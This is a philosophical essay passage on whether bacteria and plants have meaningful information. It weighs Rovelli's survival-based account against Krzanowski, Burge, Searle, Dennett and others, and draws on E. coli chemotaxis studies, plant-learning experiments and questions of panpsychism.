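In his 2025 review, Krzanowski proposes limiting meaning to systems with some capacity for language. This limit would exclude bacteria, but soon afterwards he again lists cells, plants and viruses as possible agents. It would also seem to exclude dogs and babies. He counts music among the non-linguistic things that conscious agents create, and in 2020 he remarked that some animals apparently enjoy Mozart or Bach. It is also unclear what a capacity for language is. If it means using words with understanding, the definition presupposes meaning, and if it means arranging symbols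 by rules, it does not require understanding, as Searle's Chinese Room was meant to show.

Requiring consciousness fits better with what Krzanowski says about the seat of meaning, though he adds in a note that conscious agents may include artificial systems. This definition is not circular, because we can say what a pain is like without mentioning meaning. But consciousness alone does not produce meaning either. Searle gives the example of an anxiety that is conscious but not about anything. The obvious candidates for what distinguishes it from a fear of dogs are that the fear usually occurs when dogs are around and that it helps people avoid them. Krzanowski would therefore need both consciousness and something like Rovelli's ingredients.

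He could also decline to define agents in simpler terms. He holds that the mind is a biological phenomenon but not a reducible one, and that meaningful information emerges from physical information and has features that physical information lacks. This position is consistent and may be true, but it doesn't explain how meaning arises, and his only reason for excluding the bacterium would be that it doesn't seem to have a mind.

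Krzanowski could instead require a specific ability, such as the learning that Dretske once required or Burge's perceptual constancy. A bacterium with a single fixed switch has neither ability. Both can be defined without reference to meaning or consciousness, so a definition of this sort could help to explain meaning. But a physical system can have these abilities, so by adopting such a definition Krzanowski would accept that correlation plus some physical condition is enough for meaning, which he set out to deny. He and Rovelli would then disagree only about how demanding the condition should be, and whether information has meaning for any real bacterium would depend on what the bacterium can do.

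## What bacteria and plants do, and whether it counts as meaning

Real bacteria do not have the left-right switch of Rovelli's example. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* cannot steer. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. If the water is getting richer in something the cell can eat, the next tumble tends to come later. Runs towards food therefore last longer on average, and over many runs the cell drifts towards it.

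### From receptor to motor

The cell is too small to measure a difference in concentration between its two ends before random jostling turns it round. It depends instead on the difference between the concentration now and the concentration a few seconds ago. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, describe the machinery, which works in four steps:

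1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants, such as the amino acids serine and aspartate.
2. An enzyme called CheA sits beside the receptors and attaches phosphate groups to a messenger protein, CheY. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active.
3. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motors that turn the flagella, the cell's propellers. The motors switch from anticlockwise to clockwise, the bundle of flagella falls apart and the cell tumbles. When there is less of this CheY, the cell keeps running. Another enzyme, CheZ, quickly strips the phosphates off again.
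4. Two more enzymes change the receptors themselves. CheR adds methyl groups, which make CheA more active, and CheB removes them. How fast they work depends on how active the receptors are, so together they bring CheA back to its usual level, even if the attractant stays.

The fourth step is slow, which gives the cell its memory. CheA reacts to a change in about a twentieth of a second, but the methyl groups take around ten seconds to adjust. The attractant bound to the receptors reflects the current concentration, the methyl groups reflect the concentration a little earlier, and CheA's activity depends on both. While the concentration is rising, the methyl groups lag behind, so CheA's activity stays below its usual level and the run continues.

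Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, tested the memory by disabling parts of it. The aspartate receptor has four sites where methyl groups attach, and they built all sixteen combinations of working and disabled sites. Cells with all four sites working could respond to concentrations across a nearly ten-thousandfold range, and each lost site cut that range almost tenfold. Cells with only one working site could not follow a gradient on a plate of soft agar.

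Nothing in *E. coli* corresponds to a place or a direction, whereas state L in Rovelli's bacterium seemed to mean "food on the left". A low level of phosphate-carrying CheY is best translated as something like "conditions are improving", or perhaps just "keep going". Some larger cells are better candidates for having a state that means "food that way". The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, seems to sense a gradient across its own body and head in the direction it has estimated.

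Experimenters often use MeAsp, an attractant that resembles aspartate but that *E. coli* does not break down for food. The cells still swim towards it, much as the frog snaps at a pellet. As with the frog, whether they are making a mistake depends on whether their state is about food or about whatever fits the receptor.

### How much information the cell gets

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information a cell's chemistry carries about whether conditions are improving, and how well the cell uses it. They first calculated the maximum speed at which any swimmer of this type could climb a gradient, given the rate at which it receives information. This maximum rises with the square root of the rate, so quadrupling the rate doubles the maximum speed.

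Mattingly and colleagues then measured the rate. Fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ show how often the two proteins meet inside a single living cell, and therefore how active CheA is. They fixed 442 cells in place, raised and lowered the concentration of MeAsp by 10%, ten times each way, and recorded how CheA responded. In 262 cells they recorded how much CheA's activity fluctuated at a constant concentration. Finally, they tracked freely swimming cells in four shallow gradients, for a total of more than 100,000 seconds in each.

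In a gradient where the concentration rises by about 22% per millimetre, their figures give about 0.009 bits of information a second. The cells drifted up it at roughly 0.9 micrometres a second, or 4% of their swimming speed, which is 66% of the fastest drift possible with that little information. A cell would need a full bit per run, or about a bit a second, to settle whether the concentration was rising or falling. If the cell reduced each run to a single yes or no, a hundredth of a bit would correspond to being right about 56% of the time, compared with 90% for the switch in Rovelli's bacterium.

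The cell gets so little information because most of what reaches it is lost in its own noisy chemistry. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell showed that the random arrival of molecules at a sensor's surface limits how accurate it can be, and argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, compared the information in CheA's activity with the information in the arriving molecules. In very shallow gradients, the cell's chemistry captured at best about 1% of the available information. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, mostly because the limit levels off. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule climbed much faster than *E. coli*.

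Robert Endres, a physicist at Imperial College London, doubts that the cell needs more. In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), he cites an earlier finding that bacterial drift varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) offers an explanation. After a tumble, the cell is equally likely to set off in any direction. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and in a shallow gradient these errors cancel in the average drift. They do not cancel for a cell that estimates a direction and then follows it, because a bad estimate sends it the wrong way. Endres's calculation assumes that the noise is simple. It does not contradict the simulations, because a cell with a cleaner signal could respond to it more strongly and so might still climb faster.

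It also matters where in the cell one measures. An *E. coli* cell has several motors, all of which receive the same CheY signal. In *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System*, Nakamura, Fukuoka and colleagues (2025) attached beads to two motors on one cell and recorded which way each turned. Agreement beyond chance indicates how much each motor depends on the shared signal, whatever the signal is about. In three normal cells, each motor shared at least 0.1 to 0.4 bits of information with the chemistry upstream, and at most 0.5 to 0.8. In three cells without CheR and CheB, the upper bound fell below 0.2. But Nakamura and colleagues calculate that in a shallow gradient the chemistry holds at most about 0.04 bits about whether the cell is swimming up or down. More than half of the information the motors share with the rest of the cell therefore has nothing to do with the food.

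These results fit Rovelli's account fairly well. The correlation between CheA's activity and the water is real, weak and measurable, and it affects where the cell ends up. Bacteria that can follow gradients do better in patchy surroundings than bacteria that only swim about. The 2021 study also separated useful bits from useless ones, the kind of distinction Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted. Information about how fast the concentration is changing now helps a cell climb, but information about earlier changes does not. However, the experimenters measured climbing speed, not deaths, so their results do not give a value for M, the difference the correlation makes to survival.

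### Roots, tendrils and the pea maze

Krzanowski illustrates the trend he dislikes with *The foundations of plant intelligence*, a 2017 article by Anthony Trewavas, a plant scientist at the University of Edinburgh. Trewavas has argued since 1999 that plants learn, and he defines their intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual. In *Plant intelligence dux*, a rebuttal of two critics, he recalls his laboratory's surprising finding that a touch or a flash of blue light changed the calcium level inside plant cells in less than a tenth of a second.

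Matthen's *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* describes how Charles Darwin and his sons cut the tips off young roots and found that the roots no longer responded to their surroundings. Darwin compared the tip to the brain of a lower animal. Biologists have since discovered part of how plants direct their growth. When someone lays a potted plant on its side, small bodies inside certain cells sink to the new bottom, the cells send out a signal, and the stem grows faster on its lower side until it points up again. The plant then straightens the part above the bend, so it must respond to its own shape as well as to gravity.

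Some responses also depend on the past. In 1977, M. J. Jaffe rubbed pea tendrils in the dark, where they do not coil. When he moved them into the light up to two hours later, they coiled at once. In 2014, Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly disturbed *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched, in the same harmless way, and its leaves gradually stopped folding. They took this as habituation, a simple form of learning. A tired plant would also stop folding its leaves, so this interpretation depends on showing that the same plant still responds to something new. Jaffe's result needs no such control, but a stored chemical change would explain it without any learning.

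The most ambitious claim is that plants learn to associate two things, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell and the food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes. For three days, a fan always blew shortly before a light came on, from the same arm of the maze as the light for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. When the seedlings reached the fork, the fan without the light affected which arm they grew into, but it had no effect on untrained seedlings.

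Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and did not reproduce the result. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, answered that Markel's version of the protocol could not test for associative learning. They may be right, but then the original team, or someone using a protocol they accept, should replicate the effect. According to *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, a review of earlier studies of associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s, found mixed results, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones.

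A 2025 study, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, reports new evidence for learning by association. After a single session of ultrasound combined with drought, one of the two stimuli could produce the pattern of gene activity that normally goes with the other, as late as five days afterwards. The study presents this as confirmation of the pea result, but it is a different experiment on a different plant, and it measures gene activity instead of growth. At present, there is good evidence that plants adjust what they do to their own state and recent past, but only weak evidence that they learn by association.

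### Burge's line between registering and representing

Burge thinks none of this amounts to meaning. In *Origins of perception*, Burge (2026) holds that a perception picks out particular things and their features and has conditions under which it is accurate, whereas a state that merely registers information has no such conditions, even if registering it is useful. He thinks bacteria and plants only register information.

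Burge's reason is that being accurate differs from serving a biological function. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". Biological functions are always about getting something done, and an inaccurate response can still succeed at that, as when a beaver dives at a false alarm. So he thinks no account built on function or information can explain accuracy. He also argues that the science of vision uses accuracy to explain what we see and when we fall for illusions, and that it does so without translating accuracy into biological terms.

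This is why he asks for perceptual constancy. *E. coli* has something that looks like one. Over a wide range of background concentrations, it responds to the percentage change in concentration, much as we see a sheet of paper as white in both sun and shade. But a constancy has to separate a feature of the world from the perceiver's own situation, and the cell doesn't do this. CheA responds to the rate of change along the cell's own path, which is the steepness of the gradient multiplied by the cell's speed along it. A cell crossing a steep gradient at an angle can therefore get the same signal as one swimming straight up a shallow gradient, and nothing in the cell's machinery distinguishes the two cases.

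Matthen makes a similar distinction for plants. He says that a subject perceives something when it senses the thing as distinct from itself, as when a person feels a ball in the hand or hears a squeal outside the window. On his account, plants and bacteria sense but do not perceive. A creature might be sensitive to darkness simply by growing sleepy, without sensing *that* it is dark, and a shoot can grow upwards without locating gravity outside itself. Matthen adds that ants that find their way by polarised sunlight could also be said to sense without perceiving.

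Marc Artiga complains that Burge assumes what he needs to prove. This seems fair against Burge's bare assertion that talk of representation explains nothing in a bacterium, but less fair against his argument from constancy, which identifies something that *E. coli* lacks. That argument shows only that the cell does not represent the gradient. The cell could still have a cruder state about whether its current run is going well, which is all it needs. Rovelli could also reply that Burge is giving conditions for perception, while Rovelli is describing only the first link in a chain. Burge partly agrees. He thinks that the features that matter to an animal's eating, mating and navigation before it has any perceptions help determine what perception is later about, but he does not call that early stage representation.

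### Hutto and Myin: covariation is not content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject meaning in bacteria for a more general reason, which they call the *hard problem of content* in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that natural science recognises covariation, such as the match between a tree's rings and its age, as the only kind of information. Something with content represents things as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, but covariation alone does not represent anything. Anyone who claims that organisms pick up contentful information from their surroundings must therefore explain where the content came from, and Hutto and Myin think that nobody has.

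Hutto and Myin attribute a basic form of intentionality, without content, to bacteria. Natural selection has made *E. coli* respond to nutrients, and in that sense its behaviour is directed at them. A root growing towards water would have this kind of intentionality too. In their view, content begins with shared practices such as language, in which people can correct one another.

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that selection supplies what covariation lacks, a condition that the cell's behavior can fail to meet. If long runs helped the cell's ancestors because food was increasing, then the condition for a long run is that food is increasing, and a gradient of MeAsp doesn't meet it. Hutto and Myin answer that this is a condition for doing well, not for saying something true. They add, much as Fodor did, that selection does not distinguish between descriptions of the same stuff, such as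 "sugar" and "fuel".

Their objection is hard to answer for anyone who thinks the cell's state has a content as definite as a sentence's, but easier for someone like Shea, who expects the contents of simple systems to be somewhat indefinite. Hutto and Myin also face a difficulty. If infants and most animals have no contentful states, it is unclear how our ancestors, starting without any, came to treat one another's noises as *wrong*. Hutto has suggested that creatures disposed to conform, and to bring others into line, could have started this practice. Perhaps they could, but if a tendency to bring others into line can develop into content by degrees, it is harder to rule out that a tendency to tumble when food runs low is an early stage of the same thing.

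Their position on the opening question is compatible with both Rovelli's claim that the bacterium's state has a sort of intentionality and Krzanowski's use of the word "meaning" only for something that people do together.

### Basal cognition

Researchers on *basal cognition* start with the simplest organisms and ask which of the abilities we call cognitive they already have. Pamela Lyon, a leading advocate, thinks that definitions which begin with the human case build in human peculiarities. She defines cognition as whatever an organism uses to become familiar with its surroundings, value them and deal with them so that it survives and thrives. The biologist Michael Levin compares agents by how far their goals extend in space and time. By that standard a single bacterium is an agent, but a very limited one, because its memory lasts several seconds and its swimming runs cover about twenty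 micrometres.

Their main reason is that nerve cells work with ion channels and electrical signals that organisms without nerves already used, so drawing the line at the first brain would look arbitrary. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a recent review, similarly defines an organism as having cognition if it integrates relevant information and adjusts its later responses to its own state, past interactions and environment. The review reserves "intelligence" for flexible problem solving when several responses are possible, and says that neither term implies consciousness.

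*E. coli* meets this standard because its tumbling depends on the recent past as well as the present. A pea plant also meets it, whether or not the maze result holds up, because a tendril rubbed two hours ago behaves differently in the light from an untouched one.

Memory makes an awkward threshold, though. Kargeti and colleagues deleted single genes of the chemotaxis system and let each strain evolve for thirty rounds on soft agar, where the cells that follow food best spread furthest. Strains without receptors, CheA or CheY never recovered. Those without CheR, which is half of the memory system, evolved to spread up to about half as far as the normal strain. One of these evolved strains also drifts up gradients in liquid, less efficiently than the normal strain and apparently without the short-term memory that textbooks describe as essential. A threshold based on memory would therefore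 include the normal strain but might exclude the evolved one, although both find food.

Rovelli's survival condition treats the two strains alike, because in both a correlation with the surroundings helps the cell. A defender of the memory test therefore needs to say what memory adds. One good answer is that memory lets something that is no longer there affect what the organism does now. This is a small step towards thinking about absent things, which Fodor found that correlation lacks. But memory alone is not enough, since a bent paper clip keeps a trace of the bending and nobody would call it cognitive. The researchers exclude it by requiring that the memory serve the organism's own needs, which is much the same condition as Rovelli's.

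| Proposed threshold | *E. coli* | Pea plant |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation that helps the organism survive | meets it | meets it |
| Adaptive behaviour that depends on the past | meets it, with a memory of seconds | meets it, with a memory of hours |
| Sensing a thing as distinct from oneself | does not | does not |
| Perceptual constancy | does not | does not, on present evidence |
| Taking part in practices of correction | does not, though its behaviour has a target | does not, though its growth has a target |

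Plants and bacteria get the same result on all five thresholds. Experiments like the pea maze drive much of the dispute over plant intelligence, but none of these thresholds depends on its outcome. The dispute would matter for Dretske's earlier account, which required learning.

### Does a concept this broad become trivial?

Krzanowski thinks that assigning meaning to every response by a living thing "would run the risk of trivializing the concept". He doubts that one well-defined concept could cover both the simplest responses and human thought.

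Rovelli's concept of meaning does not apply to everything, even within a single species, so it is not trivial in that way. An *E. coli* cell without CheA has all the surroundings and most of the chemistry of a normal cell, but no link between the food and its tumbling. The concept also applies to only some of a cell's states. These include the methyl groups on the receptors and the phosphates on CheY, while the cell's exact length may correlate with many things that make no difference to its survival. The amount of information varies too, with rates from about 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second in Mattingly and colleagues' gradients. Every organism probably has some meaningful states, so it is more useful to ask which states are meaningful than to say that an organism has some, which would tell us little more than that it is alive.

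Using "meaning" broadly is harmless if the cases share a core, as it was with "work" in physics. The best candidate for that core is a state that guides what an organism does, where the action's success depends on a condition that may not hold. Bacterial signals and human beliefs could both fit this description.

But it leaves out most of what interests us about human meaning. A person can think that there is *no* sugar here, or that there would be if someone had gone shopping, without acting on either thought. A cell's CheY level cannot be negated, combined with another thought or kept from affecting the motors.

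Trewavas blurs this difference more than Rovelli does. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defends his broad definition of intelligence by arguing that psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers also define it as adaptive behaviour. But Trewavas (2016), in *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants*, treats error correction and the ability to count to five as signs of intention, and environmental awareness as a likely sign of consciousness. The Venus flytrap, the best-known plant that counts, closes after two touches to its trigger hairs and starts to make digestive enzymes after about five. A chemical that builds up with each touch and fades between touches would be enough to produce this behaviour. The broad definition would be fine if Trewavas drew only conclusions that follow from adaptive behaviour, but his conclusions depend on the ordinary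 sense of intelligence. Krzanowski was worried about this misuse, and his criticism of it is sound.

Krzanowski suggests two remedies. One is a middle course between treating nature as human and treating humans as exceptions to it. On this view, human cognition is exceptional but emerges from simpler biological functions. This fits his idea of a spectrum of meaning, with a bacterium possibly near the bottom. The other remedy is to keep to widely recognised definitions. But Burge, Hutto and Myin, and Lyon all have carefully considered definitions that other people accept, and they disagree about the bacterium, the frog and sometimes the baby. Krzanowski would still have to choose one and defend it.

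## Whether having meaning requires having a mind

Krzanowski's worry about trivialising meaning leads to his charge that using one concept of meaning for both cells and people amounts to panpsychism. But a concept can apply to both amoebas and people without implying much about amoebas. Both digest food, for example, though amoebas have no stomachs. To get from meaning in bacteria to panpsychism, Krzanowski has to assume that anything with meaning has a mind and that meaning extends well beyond living things.

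The Greek philosopher Thales reasoned similarly in the sixth century BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that things with minds move themselves, noticed that magnets do, and concluded that magnets have minds. People today agree that a compass needle moves but deny that moving is enough for having a mind. Krzanowski's charge likewise depends on whether having meaning is enough for having a mind.

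### From bacteria to everything else

If plants and single cells had minds, the result would be biopsychism rather than panpsychism, because rocks and hurricanes have close to zero semantic information on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory.

The charge of panpsychism would apply to more things if machines such as the pump with a thermostat counted, but a world in which cells and pumps had minds while rivers and stars did not would still not be panpsychist. It would also apply to more things if any score above zero were enough, since a rock's information has very little value but perhaps more than zero. Even then, panpsychists usually attribute mind to the basic constituents of matter, so the test case is something like an electron.

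A lone electron does not decay, so no correlation can help it survive. But an electron can pair with a positron, its antimatter counterpart, to form an atom that lasts until the two annihilate each other. Each particle's spin can point up or down. If the spins match, the atom lasts about 140 nanoseconds on average. If they are opposite, there is an even chance that it will last only about an eighth of a nanosecond.

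Suppose a source makes these atoms with spins that always match and are up as often as down. After one nanosecond, fewer than 1% of the electrons are gone. If the spins were unrelated, they would be opposite half the time, a quarter of the atoms would be the short-lived kind, and about 25% of the electrons would be gone by then. By Rovelli's formula, the correlation has an M of about 0.25, higher than the bacterium's 0.20.

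Rovelli excludes the electron because it is not alive. Requiring the system to keep taking in new information would exclude it too, as it excluded the lumps of ice. Without a restriction like these, some electrons would have meaningful information under the formula, and anyone who thinks that meaning requires a mind would have to conclude that those electrons have minds. This would not be panpsychism, because most electrons never meet a positron, but it shows that Rovelli needs his restriction to living things.

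### Searle's connection principle

Searle ties meaning to minds because of his *connection principle*. He argued in 1990 that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious.

Searle had a worry much like Krzanowski's. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, quotes his warning that if we give up the distinction between real and "as if" intentionality, "everything would become mental", because we can treat anything as if it had a mind for some purpose or other. For example, we can say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. But Rovelli can also exclude the stone, because reaching the ground does not help it continue to exist.

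Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs Searle's argument that a mental state can be about something only if it could become conscious. A thought presents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls its *aspectual shape*. The evening star is the planet Venus, but someone who believes that the evening star is beautiful may not believe that Venus is. Searle holds that while she is asleep, her belief is only a state of her neurons, and the facts about her neurons do not determine whether it presents the planet as the evening star or as Venus. On his view, it is a belief about the evening star only because she would think of the planet in that way if the belief became conscious. A state that could never become conscious would therefore have no aspectual shape, and so would not be about anything.

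Kriegel points out that if "could" in the principle means bare possibility, the principle excludes nothing, because even an amoeba could arguably have been conscious. He suggests that it should mean "consistent with the laws of psychology". This is a sensible reading, but no known law of psychology settles whether a bacterium could be conscious. The principle therefore implies only that a bacterium's states lack meaning unless it has some capacity for consciousness, and biopsychists think that it does.

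The principle also makes unconscious beliefs hard to understand. Searle counts a sleeping person's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris as a real mental state, but not the brain processes that regulate the heartbeat. Yet he describes both as purely neurophysiological. In his view, the belief differs because it can cause a conscious thought. González-Castán objects that by this reasoning a seed would be an unconscious tree, because it can grow into one.

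Kriegel mainly objects to the claim that neurons cannot fix an aspectual shape. Neurons have causes, histories and correlations with things outside the head, and theories like Dretske's and Millikan's use these relations to explain how a state can be about one thing and not another. Searle replies that these relations cannot explain it, because rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always found together, so any relation a person's neurons have to one they also have to the other.

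Kriegel asks how a *conscious* thought can be about rabbits. If some subtle natural relation explains it, unconscious states could have that relation too. If nothing natural explains it, naturalism is false. Krzanowski dismisses Descartes's dualism as "Never-never land", so he would presumably accept the natural explanation. But then he has no general reason to think that only conscious beings can have states with meaning.

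Kriegel is sympathetic to the idea that intentionality depends on consciousness, but he also describes a way to explain the behavior of simple animals without intentionality. When a fish detects a whale and flees, there may be no fact about whether its brain state is about a whale or about undetached whale parts, but the information in that state can still explain why the fish fled. One could say the same of a bacterium if there is no fact about whether its state is about sugar or about fuel.

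### Does all meaning come from experience?

Searle's principle belongs to a family of views that explain how mental states can be about things by appeal to what it is like to have an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes these views by their strength. The strongest is that every intentional state is an experience. Few philosophers accept this, because a standing belief that grass is green does not seem to be an experience. Most defenders allow that some intentional states are not experiences but hold that these get their content at least partly from states that are. The weakest version is that some intentional states are experiences.

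Rovelli could accept the weakest version, and several well-known arguments support only that version. In one, a brain is kept alive in a vat, and a computer feeds it the signals that a normal brain receives while its owner lies on a beach. It seems that the brain in the vat would also believe it was on a beach. If so, experience may be enough to give a state content, but it does not follow that nothing else is enough.

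The argument from *determinacy* is a greater threat to Rovelli because, if it succeeds, only consciousness can give a thought a definite content. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit "plus", but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the same answers as "plus" for those numbers and 5 for any others. Defenders of the argument claim that her behaviour, brain and surroundings don't settle which rule she means. Since she does mean "plus", they conclude that her experience of the thought settles it.

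This argument implies dualism, which Krzanowski rejects. If all the physical facts together do not determine the content of her thought, but consciousness does, then consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. The argument also has little bearing on bacteria, because nobody needs to claim that a bacterium's state is as definite as the thought of "plus".

Some defenders of the moderate version allow meaning in states that nobody could experience. Kriegel has since proposed that an unconscious state is about whatever an ideally rational interpreter would take it to be about. On that view, a bacterium's switch might be about food without the bacterium being conscious or having a mind, because the conscious states that ground the switch's content would be those of a possible interpreter. Its meaning would then depend on interpretation, as the value of money does and a pain does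 not, which would suit Searle's view of information better than Rovelli's.

The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the approach a "nonstarter" as a general account, because much intentionality is unconscious. That seems too quick, since the moderate versions are meant to explain unconscious intentionality. But their defenders still have to show that experience explains unconscious intentional states better than the causal relations and histories those states share with conscious ones.

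### Content without consciousness

Millikan's theory is the most direct alternative. She explains why a frog's signal means "frog food here" without mentioning what, if anything, the frog feels. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* uses her theory to defend the idea that some mental processes can never become conscious. If intentionality comes from function, a state can have it even if it can never be experienced.

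Rovelli replies that the physical basis of the information brains work with is correlation that affects survival. If he is right, minds depend on meaningful information, not the other way around. It is somewhat understandable that Krzanowski thought otherwise, because Rovelli writes that the bacterium "'knows' something external", and the inner quotation marks are easy to overlook.

Dennett rejects an assumption that Searle shares with many of his opponents, that there is always a fact about what a state really means. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes an American drinks machine built to accept quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts it into a state that we can take to mean "quarter". Its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, has the same effect. At first we might say that the machine is making mistakes. If people in Panama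 keep it because it accepts their coins, its state comes to mean "quarter-balboa". Dennett thinks there need be no exact moment when the meaning changes, and no hidden fact about what the state really means in the meantime.

Dennett thinks the same is true of people. *Natural teleology and logic* quotes his example of Jones, who says "horse" when he sees a horse and one day says it of a schmorse, an animal that only looks like one. Either Jones has made a mistake, or he has all along been in a state that means "horse or schmorse". Dennett says that anyone who is sure Jones must really be in one state or the other believes in *original intentionality*, another name for underived meaning, and lists Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Kripke as believers. Dennett holds that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection in much the way that the machine's state gets its meaning from its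 makers and users. If so, a belief differs from a bacterium's state only in degree.

Dennett (2018) aims "to preserve gradualism, which abhors giant leaps". Pollack also thinks that meaning could have entered the world gradually, and recalls Dennett's comparison with the Prime Mammal. It answers the argument that, because every mammal has a mammal for a mother, there must have been either an endless line of mammals or none. Mammals evolved from other animals in steps too small for any one animal to count as the first mammal. Likewise, there may have been no first creature whose states had meaning.

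Gradualism removes the need for a first meaningful state, but it does not show that a bacterium's states have any meaning. Mammals also evolved gradually, and that does not make a bacterium slightly mammalian. The case that a bacterium's states have meaning has to rest on what those states do, such as guiding it to food.

Dennett was willing to describe cells as agents without attributing consciousness to them. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, urge biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones". SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that they are careful not to claim that such simple systems are conscious. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose looking for cognition in how efficiently living things, from single cells upwards, search for solutions to their problems. A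 cell that reaches food faster than it would by moving at random would then be cognitive to some extent, whether or not it feels anything.

Evolving Thoughts' *Do bacteria think* calls talk of bacterial intelligence "at best a kind of useful rhetoric". That may be a fair criticism of the word "intelligence", which suggests reasoning, but it applies less to a measure of search efficiency, which anyone can check.

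### Minds in every cell

Some people, including Thompson, would accept Krzanowski's conclusion, at least for living things. Thompson thinks that life and mind share a form of organisation, an idea he developed with the biologist Francisco Varela. A cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Thompson regards its responses as a simple kind of cognition, with or without feeling, because it has to keep making itself to exist. Rovelli could adopt the requirement of self-production, which would exclude the pump, without agreeing that everything that produces itself is cognitive.

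The psychologist Arthur Reber goes further than Thompson and holds that every cell is sentient. In a 2019 book, he argued that feeling began with the first cells and that all later minds evolved from theirs. Part of his case is that if feeling first appeared in animals with nervous systems, it is hard to explain how cells with no feeling came to produce it together. On his view, evolution only had to elaborate on feeling that already existed.

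Critics who tie feeling to nervous systems can point out that being alive does not seem to be enough for feeling in humans, the one case we know well. Under a general anaesthetic, a person's cells go on living and responding to their surroundings, but the person feels nothing. Reber could answer that the cells still feel something. But then we could not use people's reports of what they feel, which are our best evidence about consciousness, to learn whether cells feel anything.

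Reber's reasoning is also hard to limit to cells. The first cells formed from molecules, and if feeling cannot arise from parts that have none, the molecules must have had it too. If feeling can arise from such parts, it could have arisen later, with nervous systems. Many panpsychists argue in much this way, from the difficulty of explaining how experience could come from matter that lacks it. The argument concerns feeling, not meaning, so Rovelli's definition gives no reason to adopt it.

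SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) responds to a preprint in which Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin urge readers to be open to consciousness in things other than brains. The post accepts that general premise but argues that Rouleau and Levin take it too far.

### Rovelli's relational world

Rovelli's later writing sounds friendlier to panpsychism than his 2016 paper did because of his interpretation of quantum physics, *relational quantum mechanics*. Adlam (2024) explains it in *The Combination Problem for Relational Quantum Mechanics*. When a physicist, Alice, measures a particle, she gets a definite result. But for someone outside the laboratory, quantum theory describes Alice and the particle as jointly in a state that still includes every possible result. Rovelli's solution is that the result is a fact *relative to Alice*. Some other interpretations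 make facts relative only to beings like us, but Rovelli makes them relative to every physical system. When two particles interact, there are facts about each of them relative to the other.

Rovelli (2021), in *Relations and Panpsychism*, suggests that this partly vindicates panpsychists, because consciousness always involves a perspective, and that aspect of it turns out to be universal. He adds that the same fact undermines the motivations for genuine panpsychism. Adlam quotes him calling his view "a very mild form of panpsychism" and also saying that it is perhaps not panpsychism at all, because nothing in the relations between systems is specifically mental.

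One common motivation for panpsychism is that physics describes only how things relate to one another, which seems to leave open that they also have an inner nature. Consciousness is the only candidate for that nature that we know directly. If only relations exist, there is no inner nature to explain. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that relations need things to relate. Closer To Truth's *The Relational Cosmos* describes correlations as relating the values that properties take when systems interact, which does not require underlying objects with their own natures.

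Adlam thinks that relational quantum mechanics would be a form of panpsychism if the facts relative to a particle came with experience. She describes a case that poses a problem for this idea. Two particles can interact so that physicists can describe the result equally well as a correlation between their up-and-down spins or between their left-and-right spins. The theory then seems to give one particle facts about the other's spin in both directions at once, which no human observer could know together. If the particle experienced those facts, its experience would be incoherent. The problem doesn't arise if the facts are only relations, because then the particle doesn't know anything.

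In *Tractatus Quanticus*, Covoni and Rovelli compare perspectives to reference frames. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passing train, and neither speed depends on anyone noticing it. If all facts are relative in this way, relative information is no less physical than speed. This gives Rovelli another answer to Krzanowski's objection that physical information ought to be absolute.

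Covoni and Rovelli define meaning much more narrowly than perspective, as "evolutionarily or biologically relevant information". An electron can therefore have a perspective without anything having meaning for it. Rovelli earlier remarked that a mind needs a brain, so things can have meaning for a bacterium even though it has no mind. On these definitions, calling every interaction perspectival uses some of the panpsychist's vocabulary without accepting panpsychism.

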